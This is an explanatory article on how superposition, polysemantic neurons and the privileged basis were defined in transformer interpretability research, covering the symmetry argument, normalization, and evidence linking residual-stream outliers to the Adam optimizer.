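# How Superposition and the Privileged Basis Were Formalized in Transformer Interpretability, 2021 to 2022

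## Features, neurons and the idea inherited from vision models

Superposition occurs in a neural network when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in German" or "this patch of the image contains a curve". A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that the network's architecture treats differently from other directions. Both terms are used in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to reverse engineer trained networks, much as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program.

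The idea of superposition came from work on image classifiers and remained only a suggestion for some years. Between December 2021 and September 2022, researchers at Anthropic published three papers that contributed definitions, an experiment on language models, and a family of networks small enough to study exhaustively. The researchers' larger aim was to understand transformers, the architecture behind most current language models.

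### Vectors, directions and read-outs

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called an activation vector. A list of 512 numbers can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space. The space of all the vectors a layer could output is its activation space. A basis is a set of axes for describing points in that space. The default basis has one axis for each number in the list, but rotated axes would describe the same points just as well, with different numbers. A direction is an arrow from the origin, which may run along one axis or combine hundreds of them.

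A feature's strength is read from an activation vector by taking the dot product of that vector with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. Suppose a layer with only two coordinates represents "German text" along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the feature is active with strength 2. The activation vector is then (1.2, 1.6). Its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 0.72 + 1.28 = 2, which recovers the strength. Its dot product with the perpendicular (orthogonal) direction (−0.8, 0.6) is −0.96 + 0.96 = 0, so a second feature could use that direction without either feature affecting the other's read-out. But if the second feature lay along (1, 0), its read-out would be 1.2 even when it was absent. This false signal is called interference, and much of the theory of superposition concerns how much of it a network can tolerate.

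Networks also need nonlinear steps. The simplest common one is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which acts on each coordinate separately, turning negative numbers into zero and leaving positive numbers unchanged. ReLU can remove small interference. If a read-out gives 2 for a feature that is present and 0.2 for one that is absent, subtracting 0.3 and then applying ReLU leaves 1.7 and 0.

A transformer language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), or the framework paper, describes a model that begins with an embedding, which turns each token into a vector. That vector starts the residual stream, a running sum at each token position. Next comes a series of blocks, each made of an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Both layers take a linear projection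 of the residual stream as input and add their output back into it. Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP layer works on each position separately. The MLP layer multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies ReLU or a similar function to each number, and projects the result back down to the original length. After the last block, an unembedding converts the vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

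### Features as directions

The best-known evidence that networks represent properties as directions comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model learns for the words in its vocabulary. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) used vectors from a model trained only to predict words in broadcast news. When they subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and added the vector for "woman", the result was very close to the vector for "queen". This suggests that the step from "man" to "woman" is a gender direction, and that the same step works from any starting word. They tested the idea on 8,000 grammatical analogies, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?". Their largest vectors gave the right word almost 40% of the time, while guessing would have been right in a small fraction of one percent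 of cases.

The arithmetic is less reliable than its fame suggests. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) tested it on a later set of word vectors without excluding any words from the possible answers. The nearest word to the result was the starting word 93% of the time, as if king − man + woman gave "king". The method works because researchers exclude the three input words. Even then, for plurals, picking the starting word's nearest neighbour and ignoring the rest of the analogy was right 70% of the time. Some of the effect is real, since the full method still beat such shortcuts in every category, though by widely varying margins.

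*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), hereafter the toy-models paper, defines a representation as linear if each feature i has a direction W_i, and features active with strengths x_1, x_2 and so on produce the activation vector x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + … The features can be complicated functions of the input. For example, a weighted sum of a photograph's pixels can't determine whether it contains a dog. Only the last step, from the strengths of the features to the activation vector, has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues expected networks to represent features this way mainly because the next layer begins with a matrix multiplication, which is a batch of dot products, so it can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step. Extracting a feature in some other format would take more layers. They allowed that such formats are possible but guessed that they are inefficient.

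The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues considered "any function of the input", which would admit odd mixtures such as cat plus car. They also considered "any property a human can understand", but this would exclude, for example, an unfamiliar chemical regularity that AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure model, might have learned. They worked with a third definition, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They conceded that this is slightly circular. The definition also means that nobody has a list of a real network's true features to check a theory against.

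### Clean neurons and mixed ones

In these papers, a neuron is a coordinate axis of a layer whose axes are special, typically because the layer applies a function such as ReLU to each coordinate. If features are directions, they are basis-aligned when they coincide with neurons. Vision researchers had disagreed for years about whether features are basis-aligned.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated single neurons in two image classifiers, then the images that scored highest along random directions in the same layers. The two sets looked equally coherent. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the space as a whole carries the meaning and that the individual axes are no more meaningful than other directions, which was already the accepted view of word vectors.

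In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) counted the concepts that neurons detected instead of relying on visual impressions. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel, and counted a neuron as detecting a concept if the regions where it fired most strongly overlapped enough with the labelled regions. Then they applied a random rotation to the 256-dimensional activation space of one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and counted again. The rotated axes matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. The rotation lost no information. When they retrained the upper layers of a similar network on rotated activations, it reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% without the rotation.

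The count is better evidence than a handful of top images, which can look coherent for almost any direction. Zhou and colleagues found cases where a mixed direction gave convincing pictures but matched its concept poorly over the whole dataset. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, reports a result in between, that random directions often seem interpretable, but at a lower rate than neurons. So the axes were special in practice, but these findings did not explain why.

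The curve detector is the standard example of a neuron that seems to match one feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay from researchers then at OpenAI, described a family of these neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. Each responds to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels at one preferred orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Several kinds of evidence support this. An image optimised to excite one of these neurons shows a curve. When the researchers rotated a photograph that excited one neuron, its response weakened and the neuron tuned to the next orientation responded more strongly. They also found a curve-detecting procedure in the network's weights, and reproduced much of the behaviour with weights they set by hand.

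The same network contains a neuron, number 55 in layer 4e, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its optimised images show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests that the neuron isn't detecting some subtle shape that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to a single feature is monosemantic. *Feature Visualization* had already shown pictures of this neuron, and *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) has similar hybrid images from another set of experiments, including one that mixes a yellow dog with a bathtub.

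Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to reverse engineering because their ambiguity multiplies across connections. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which one cannot examine separately.

### Superposition as of 2020

*Zoom In* also proposed how these neurons arise. One middle layer of InceptionV1 has a fairly pure car detector, which responds to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that appear to mainly detect dogs, rather than having its own car neuron as one would expect. Olah and colleagues named this superposition.

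"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" suggested that a vision model saves neurons by spreading its car feature across neurons that mainly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can still work out which was present, so the network doesn't need to dedicate a neuron to cars. There is room for extra features like this because, although a space with n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Features along these directions interfere with each other only a little.

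The car circuit is decent evidence against the possibility that the network never learned to tell cars from dogs, because it had separated them before mixing them again. But a feature spread across several neurons does not show that the layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Nobody had counted the features in that layer, and a layer with more dimensions than features could also spread its car feature across several neurons. Olah and colleagues presented the essay's broader claims as speculative, and their account of superposition was a plausible explanation of one circuit in one network.

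That was still roughly the position two years later. In June 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote in *Softmax Linear Units* (the SoLU paper, named after the activation function it introduced) that researchers often treated superposition as the default explanation because it seemed more compelling than the others, although there was "little evidence" for it. That September, Elhage and colleagues wrote in the toy-models paper that they knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously demonstrated superposition in a neural network.

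### An observation and one possible cause

Polysemanticity is the observation that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Superposition is the hypothesis that this happens because a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The SoLU paper draws this distinction explicitly.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons and no ReLU could represent "dog" along (0.7, 0.7) and "car" along (0.7, −0.7). The first neuron responds to both dogs and cars, so it is polysemantic. But the two features are at right angles, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. Adding a third feature, "boat", creates superposition, because three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to one another and no rotation can give each feature its own axis. Superposition can also occur where there are no neurons to be polysemantic,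 as in a word embedding, whose axes have no special status.

Another possibility is that a neuron that looks polysemantic tracks a single concept that people have no name for. Elhage and colleagues raised this in the SoLU paper and could not rule it out, but they thought polysemanticity was the simpler explanation for a neuron that fires on cat heads, paws and car fronts.

People still confuse polysemanticity with superposition, partly because *Zoom In* introduced both terms and offered superposition as an explanation for polysemanticity. It used "superposition" for the visible spreading of the car feature over dog neurons, which is close to an observation itself. The definition based on having more features than neurons came later. The everyday physical sense of the word, a sum of several states, doesn't imply a shortage of dimensions either. When a layer has more features than neurons,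 some features must share neurons, but features can also share neurons when there are enough for each to have its own. The difference matters in practice because a method that finds the right rotation would fix the layer with two features but not the one with three.

### What was missing in 2021

If a feature can lie along any direction, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars is to be expected, but the curve detector needs explaining. Zhou and colleagues had measured how well concepts aligned with neurons, but superposition gave no general reason to expect any alignment. An explanation would also have to cover where in a transformer it makes sense to look for meaningful neurons. The framework paper, published on December 22, 2021, addressed this question almost in passing. It mainly examined how far very small transformers could be reverse engineered. It concentrated on models with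 only attention layers, partly because Elhage and colleagues had found few interpretable neurons in MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

Researchers also had no way to change how often features and neurons align, which made explanations of polysemanticity hard to test. They could only observe which neurons in a trained network responded to a single feature. In the SoLU paper, published on June 27, 2022, Elhage and colleagues asked whether a different activation function in the MLP layers would make more neurons readable, and whether the model would perform worse as a result. If superposition is useful to a network, suppressing it should hurt performance.

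The remaining difficulty was that any count of features in InceptionV1 or a large language model depended on somebody's judgment about what the features were. "Toy Models of Superposition", published on September 14, 2022, avoids this problem by using synthetic data, where the experimenter decides what the features are, how many there are and how often each one occurs. Elhage and colleagues could then test directly when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and when its neurons each respond to a single feature.

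## Which coordinates mean something: the 2021 definition of a privileged basis

Olah and colleagues reverse engineered InceptionV1 by working out what individual neurons detected, then reading the weights between neurons as relations between those things. In the framework paper, Elhage and colleagues set out to do something similar for transformers, where there is no reason to expect the individual coordinates of many activation vectors to mean anything. They described the other vectors, whose coordinates might mean something, as having a privileged basis.

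Coordinates matter in interpretability because each weight connects one coordinate to another. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note that accompanied the SoLU paper, compared a network's parameters to a compiled program. In the SoLU paper, Elhage and colleagues compared the activations to the program's variables. A weight of 0.3 between two unexplained coordinates is as uninformative as a line of code that adds two variables when the reader doesn't know what either one holds.

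### Multiplying the coordinates away

The framework paper avoided this problem by studying transformers with no MLP layers and at most two attention layers. The team chose these models partly because it had made little progress on MLP neurons, and partly because attention had no counterpart in InceptionV1 and, on its own, allows unusually clean mathematics.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each token position, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the residual stream. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head uses these weights to sum the value vectors, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream. Given the attention pattern, everything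 else the head does is matrix multiplication.

The simplest case is a model with no layers. It embeds the current token with a matrix W_E and converts the result into scores for the next token with a matrix W_U. Their product, W_U W_E, is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and it approximates how likely each token is to follow any given token. A reader can interpret this table without knowing what the embedding's coordinates mean, because the multiplication removes them.

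Elhage and colleagues did the same for models with one attention layer. For each head, one table shows which tokens attend to which, and another shows how attending to a token changes the scores for the next token. Together, the tables describe patterns such as "keep … in mind", where an earlier "keep" and a current "in" make "mind" more likely. Because the head stores the pattern in two separate tables, a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay". The researchers often found such mistakes. In two-layer models they found induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. These heads worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens.

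With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has around 2.5 billion entries. A more serious limit is that the method doesn't work through MLP layers, because the activation function between an MLP layer's two matrices means they can't be multiplied together. To get through these layers, Elhage and colleagues expected to need the approach used for vision models, which is to find out what the neurons represent.

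### Crowded layers

They had reasons to expect readable neurons in MLP layers. The activation function should encourage features to line up with neurons. An MLP layer also has about four times as many dimensions as the residual stream, and information can bypass it, so there should be less pressure to pack several features into one neuron. In practice, the neurons were generally unreadable except about 5% of the way through the model, where they often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. In a note added in February 2023, Chris Olah called the lack of progress on MLP layers the paper's biggest weakness.

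The residual stream looked even harder to interpret. All layers communicate through it, so its dimensions act as limited bandwidth. At layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the earlier MLP layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and they must pass information to about as many neurons in the later layers. The framework paper describes this communication as "in superposition" and calls the stream a bottleneck activation, meaning a vector with fewer dimensions than those on either side.

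Some MLP neurons also had output weights nearly opposite to their input weights, so they may have been freeing space in the residual stream by deleting information that earlier layers had written. But the bandwidth argument is based on the number of neurons, and many neurons could carry overlapping information. The argument is a reason to expect more features than dimensions in the residual stream, but it doesn't show that there are more.

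### The symmetry argument

Elhage and colleagues called a basis privileged when something about the architecture, such as a sparse activation function like ReLU, "encourages neural network features to align with basis dimensions". Their argument that the residual stream has no privileged basis was short. One could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, and the model would behave the same.

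The two 2022 papers gave a more general version that uses any invertible matrix, meaning any matrix whose effect another matrix can undo. Suppose a matrix A maps an input x to an activation vector h = Ax, and a matrix B maps h to the output Bh.

1. Choose any invertible matrix M and replace A with MA. The activation vector becomes Mh.
2. Replace B with BM⁻¹, where M⁻¹ is the matrix that undoes M.
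3. The output is now BM⁻¹MAx. Since M⁻¹M has no effect, this equals BAx, the original output.

For example, let h be (2, 1), and let B compute the first coordinate plus twice the second, which gives 4. If M sends (a, b) to (a + b, a + 2b), then h becomes (3, 4). Both coordinates have changed, but the adjusted read-out BM⁻¹, which has weights (0, 1), still gives 4.

The original read-out used both coordinates, but the new one uses only the second. Someone examining the second network might conclude that its second coordinate detects a feature, when the choice of M alone produced that correspondence. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) made the same point in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* using a two-layer linear network, where an individual neuron could represent any feature without changing the output.

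An activation function that acts on each coordinate separately breaks this symmetry. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees anticlockwise, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU doesn't change because it has no negative coordinate. Rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the two networks no longer compute the same function.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) worked out which changes made before an activation function a different matrix after it can undo. With no activation function, the later matrix can undo any invertible linear change. With ReLU, the only changes it can undo on every input are reordering the neurons and multiplying each one by a positive number. Rescaling can be undone because doubling a neuron's input also doubles its ReLU output, and the next layer can halve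 the corresponding weight. With a sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, the later matrix can undo only reordering. *Relative Representations* (2024) reports that for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, the changes that can be undone are also reordering and rescaling.

Godfrey and colleagues also proved that the changes ReLU permits are exactly those that map the set of positive neuron axes onto itself. The activation function therefore picks out the neuron axes, whatever the network has learned. They suggested that this could justify the common practice of interpreting single neurons. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues had found single neurons more interpretable than random combinations of neurons, and Godfrey and colleagues' result predicts that this difference is particular to ReLU networks.

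A vector's coordinates are arbitrary in the sense of the 2021 argument only if the vector has linear maps on both sides. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on storing model weights at lower precision, notes that the matrix after the activation function can undo a rotation of the activated neurons. But the weights before the activation function cannot fully absorb that rotation, so the model would need an extra operation to perform it.

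### Which parts of a transformer qualify

The framework paper names tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations as the vectors with a privileged basis, and its list of variables also includes the final scores. The SoLU paper lists only MLP activations as privileged, and token embeddings, the residual stream and attention vectors as non-privileged.

| Vector | Privileged basis? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
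| Token before embedding | Yes | Each coordinate stands for one vocabulary item |
| Token embedding | No | Matrices produce it and read it |
| Residual stream | No | Layers read and write it through matrices |
| Queries, keys and values | No | Only matrices, dot products and weighted sums act on them |
| Attention pattern | Yes | Each coordinate stands for one token position |
| MLP activations | Yes | The activation function acts on each coordinate |
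| Output of an MLP layer | No | A matrix has already mixed the neurons |
| Scores for the next token | Yes | Each coordinate stands for one vocabulary item |

The two lists are compatible. A token before embedding is a vector with a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, and an embedding is the learned vector that replaces it. Attention patterns are weights over token positions, and attention vectors are the queries, keys and values. The coordinates of tokens, attention patterns and final scores have known meanings. MLP activations are the only vectors in the table with a privileged basis whose meaning researchers have to discover.

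Softmax is nonlinear, but it does not give queries and keys a privileged basis because it receives only their dot products, as *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) explains. Rotating queries and keys together leaves every dot product unchanged, as do other invertible changes to the keys if the queries change to compensate. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) finds that each head allows any invertible change to its queries and keys, and another to its values.

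This freedom shrinks in models with rotary position encoding, which marks a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in its query and key by an angle that depends on the position. Any other rotation of the queries and keys must be compatible with these rotations. *GaugeQuant* shows that this leaves only separate rotations within each two-dimensional plane, so the architecture fixes the planes but not the axes within them. Values keep their full freedom. This restriction didn't apply to the models in the framework paper, which used a different position mechanism.

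### Any invertible matrix, or only rotations?

The residual stream allows any invertible M only in a simplified transformer, because real transformers normalize the stream before each layer reads it. In the framework paper, Elhage and colleagues omitted normalization because neighbouring matrices can absorb all of it except a scale factor that varies from vector to vector. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) restated the simplified argument for any invertible map, then examined normalization separately.

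The varying scale factor rules out most choices of M. RMSNorm, a simple form of normalization, divides a vector by a quantity proportional to its length. In the simplest version it divides by the length itself, so (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Suppose M doubles the first coordinate. The vector becomes (6, 4), with a length of about 7.2, and normalizing it gives about (0.83, 0.55). Halving the first coordinate to undo M gives about (0.42, 0.55), which is shorter than the correct (0.6, 0.8). The same procedure gives the correct result for (0, 5), because M doesn't stretch that vector. The error depends on the input, so no fixed matrix can correct it. Rotations and reflections avoid the problem because they never change a vector's length. Their matrices are called orthogonal.

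Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that any orthogonal matrix can rotate the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm without changing the model's output. This requires applying the matrix to the embedding and every other matrix that writes to the stream, and its inverse to every matrix that reads from the stream, including the unembedding. All layers have to use the same rotation because the stream is a running sum. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), using different rotations in consecutive blocks requires an additional matrix on the residual path. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the MLP's input matrix cancels the rotation before the activation function and the output matrix restores it afterwards. The MLP neurons therefore keep the same values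 even though the stream's coordinates change.

The older LayerNorm allows fewer rotations. It first subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, which removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). Only rotations that preserve or reverse this direction are compatible with the subtraction. LayerNorm then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, an operation that also depends on the axes. Ashkboos and colleagues moved the subtraction into the preceding matrices and the learned multipliers into the following ones. This converts the model to RMSNorm without changing its output, and allows any rotation.

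They used this freedom to compress models by rotating the stream so that most of its variation fell along a few axes, then deleting the least important axes. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, while keeping 99% of its performance on tasks for which it had received no examples.

The restriction to rotations also matters for interference, which depends on the angles between feature directions. The M from the earlier example sends the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 1) and (1, 2), which are far from perpendicular. So in a layer that allows any invertible M, the angle between two feature directions is as arbitrary as their coordinates. Normalization restricts the residual stream to rotations, which preserve angles, so the angles there are fixed even though the choice of axes is still arbitrary.

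### What a privileged basis does not guarantee

Researchers can reasonably ask whether a neuron in an MLP layer is interpretable, because the architecture fixes the axes there. The same question makes little sense for coordinate 200 of the residual stream, since an equivalent model could have any other direction as its coordinate 200. Researchers can still look for meaningful directions in such a space, for example by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman".

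An activation function can also encourage features to align with neurons. Take the layer from the previous section that represents "dog" along (0.7, 0.7) and "car" along (0.7, −0.7). Without ReLU, the two features don't interfere. If the layer applies ReLU, an active car feature of (0.7, −0.7) becomes (0.7, 0). This vector has a dot product of 0.49 with both directions, so dog and car now appear equally active. If each feature had its own neuron, ReLU would leave both intact.

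This is only an incentive, and other pressures can outweigh it. The 2021 definition combines having special axes with encouraging features to align with them, while the 2022 papers separate the two more carefully. In the toy-models paper, Elhage and colleagues wrote that an activation function makes the axes special and potentially encourages this alignment. They called a privileged basis a "minimal condition" for asking whether neurons are interpretable, and later tested the incentive directly in toy models with hidden neurons.

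The symmetry argument doesn't guarantee that features will lie off the axes in a non-privileged basis either. It implies that for every network with a feature on an axis, there is an equally good network with that feature in another direction, but it doesn't determine which one training will produce. Elhage and colleagues found in 2023 that trained transformers do favour some coordinates of the residual stream.

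### Two opposed pressures

The toy-models paper treats the privileged basis and superposition as "countervailing forces". The activation function pulls features towards the neurons, while the benefit of representing more features than there are neurons pushes them away. This could explain why the same network contains a clean curve detector and a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

The SoLU paper had already described the same conflict. Elhage and colleagues argued that the gains from packing in many rarely active features could outweigh the incentive to align. They expected even more superposition in word embeddings and the residual stream, where no activation function encourages alignment. In this form, the explanation fits almost any mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, so it cannot make predictions without some way to measure the strength of each pressure.

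Elhage and colleagues arranged the ideas into a hierarchy of four increasingly strict properties:

- **Decomposable:** the activations consist of features, and the meaning of each feature doesn't depend on the values of the others.
- **Linear:** the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions W_i.
- **Without superposition:** the matrix WᵀW is invertible. W has the feature directions as its columns, so WᵀW is the table of their dot products with one another.
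- **Basis-aligned:** every feature direction coincides with a coordinate axis. A representation is partially basis-aligned if each direction uses only a few coordinates.

A layer passes the invertibility test if its feature directions are linearly independent, even if they aren't perpendicular. Suppose two features lie along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Reading each feature along its own direction also picks up some of the other. But a read-out of (1, −0.75) gives 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, and (0, 1.25) does the reverse. This layer passes because linear read-outs can separate its features completely. Three features in a plane always fail. Two features that point in opposite directions also fail, even in three dimensions, so the test doesn't quite match the simpler definition of superposition as having more features than dimensions.

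The dog and car layer without ReLU has the first three properties but not the fourth, basis alignment. Elhage and colleagues expected decomposability and linearity to be widespread, and the other two properties to hold only sometimes. An invertible change of basis preserves the first three properties because it maps directions to directions and keeps independent directions independent. Researchers can therefore look for these three in the residual stream as well as in an MLP layer, but basis alignment is meaningful only where the architecture fixes the axes.

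## Do trained transformers obey the distinction? Tests from 2023 to 2026

If the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, its coordinates should look like measurements along random directions. A feature of strength 1 would then contribute about 1/√d to each of d coordinates, or roughly 0.03 when d = 1,280. But Tim Dettmers, who studied how to run large language models with low-precision numbers, had found that certain residual stream coordinates in large transformers reached values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate.

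In the March 2023 study of privileged bases mentioned in the previous section, Elhage and colleagues asked why these outliers lie on coordinate axes. They did not address what the outliers represent.

### Detecting alignment without knowing the features

The team used a 200-million-parameter model whose residual stream has 1,280 dimensions. On a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, they counted the coordinates whose absolute value ever exceeded 6. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 such coordinates.

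The cutoff of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis, which measures how heavily a distribution depends on extreme values. The kurtosis of one token's activation vector is the average fourth power of its coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A vector with 1,279 Gaussian coordinates of standard deviation 1 and a single coordinate of 20 has a kurtosis of about 74.

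If the axes are arbitrary, the activations should have a kurtosis of 3, the value for a Gaussian. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like Gaussian samples, apart from an overall scale. If every feature has a random direction, the activation vector is a weighted sum of such directions, so its coordinates should look Gaussian too. In the trained model, the average kurtosis was far above 3. After a fixed random rotation of the same activations, it was almost exactly 3, so the extreme values depended on the choice of axes.

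A high kurtosis shows that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that they are arbitrary, because features on the axes could also produce that value if their strengths followed a Gaussian distribution. Elhage and colleagues thought this unlikely for features that are inactive on most inputs.

### Ruling out normalization and rounding

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause because its mean subtraction and its separate learned multipliers for each coordinate depend on the axes. The researchers trained a model with a form of RMSNorm that uses one multiplier for the whole vector, which removes this dependence. This model performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

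Rounding was another possibility, because computers usually store activations in 16 or 32 bits, and adding a small number to a large one loses some of the small number's digits. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that a network might therefore benefit from keeping large and small features in different coordinates. If so, rotating a trained model should make it worse. Elhage and colleagues applied random rotations to the residual stream of the model with modified normalization and adjusted its matrices to match. The baseline's test loss was about 3.02. Rotations raised the loss slightly on average, but by much less than it varied between training runs with different random seeds.

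Rounding could still matter during training, so the team trained two more models with fixed random rotations. In the first, every layer applied the same rotation when reading from the residual stream and its inverse when writing to it. These rotations cancel in exact arithmetic, so only rounding could make this model differ from an ordinary one. In the second, every read and write had its own rotation. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the baseline, and the kurtosis of both residual streams was almost exactly 3.

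However, the model with the shared rotation still had outliers. They appeared when its layers rotated the stream's vector back into the coordinates of their own weights, where the tails were about as heavy as the baseline's. If rounding in the residual stream had caused the outliers, they should have aligned with the stream's own axes. The model with independent rotations had only small tails in its layers' coordinates, mainly in early layers. Elhage and colleagues inferred that the layers produce the outliers jointly, which requires them to use the same basis.

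The researchers had ruled out the other suspected causes, which left Adam, the optimizer used to train these models. They called this conclusion provisional because some other mechanism could also have been involved.

### How Adam favours the axes

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight by −η times its gradient, where η is the learning rate. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its gradient and v for its squared gradient, and changes the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where the small constant ε prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes a weight with consistently small gradients move about as fast as one with consistently large gradients.

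Adam divides each weight's update by that weight's own √v, so its step depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two weights have the gradient (5, 0). On Adam's first step, after bias correction, m equals the gradient and v equals its square, so Adam moves the weights by −η(1, 0). If we rotate the coordinates so that the same gradient becomes (3, 4), Adam's step becomes −η(1, 1). Rotated back into the original coordinates, this is −η(1.4, −0.2) instead of −η(1, 0), even though the loss function is the same. SGD moves the weights by −η(5, 0) in the original coordinates and −η(3, 4) in the rotated ones, which are the same step.

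*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measures the effect over whole training runs. Its model is a product of two matrices, and rotating both leaves the product and therefore the loss unchanged. Rotating the starting matrices changed the final product by about a third of its size with Adam, but by less than one part in 10¹⁵, which is rounding error, with gradient descent. A version of Adam with one scale shared by all the weights was as insensitive to rotation as gradient descent, so the dependence on axes comes from having separate scales. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs didn't affect Adam's result, because neither operation mixes coordinates.

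Adam also seems to benefit from the axes it normally works in. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that it trains transformers less well after random rotations of the parameter space. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports the same for a 125-million-parameter GPT-2.

The GPT-2 result is compatible with the 2023 finding that models with built-in rotations train normally. The GPT-2 experiment mixed weights from all over the network, while Elhage and colleagues rotated only the vectors passing between the layers and the residual stream. Adam can benefit from how a network's parameters are laid out without needing its layers to share a basis.

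### Changing the optimizer

The direct test is to train the same model with SGD. Caples and Neuhaus did this in 2024 with a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a dataset of synthetic children's stories. They trained both models to the same loss and reported that excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps, which is why they chose such a small model.

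They concluded that Adam causes the outliers. The evidence is strong for this model, but SGD differs from Adam in more than its treatment of axes, and a result from one tiny model doesn't rule out other contributing causes in larger ones.

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces a more specific intervention, an optimizer called OrthoAdam. It applies a fixed random rotation to the gradients, computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated coordinates, then rotates the step back. This keeps Adam's adaptive scaling but separates it from the axes in which the network stores its weights. The paper compares optimizers on a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using normalization with a single scale and a modified softmax that lets attention weights sum to less than one.

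| Training setup | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp, which uses only the average of squared gradients | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times longer | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times longer | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam, with LayerNorm | 188.4 | 26.6 |
| OrthoAdam, with a learned scale for each coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |
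| OrthoAdam, with ordinary softmax | 323.0 | 27.3 |

OrthoAdam removed the outliers with almost no increase in perplexity, which is better evidence for the Adam explanation than the comparison with SGD. But the last three rows show that Adam's privileged axes aren't the only cause. Removing the separate scale for each coordinate from normalization had not removed the outliers in 2023, but restoring those scales here brought the outliers back despite OrthoAdam. The scales are therefore not necessary for outliers, but they can contribute to them even when the optimizer's axes don't.

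It is harder to explain what aligned the outliers with the axes under ordinary softmax, because softmax acts across token positions and has no preferred residual stream coordinates.

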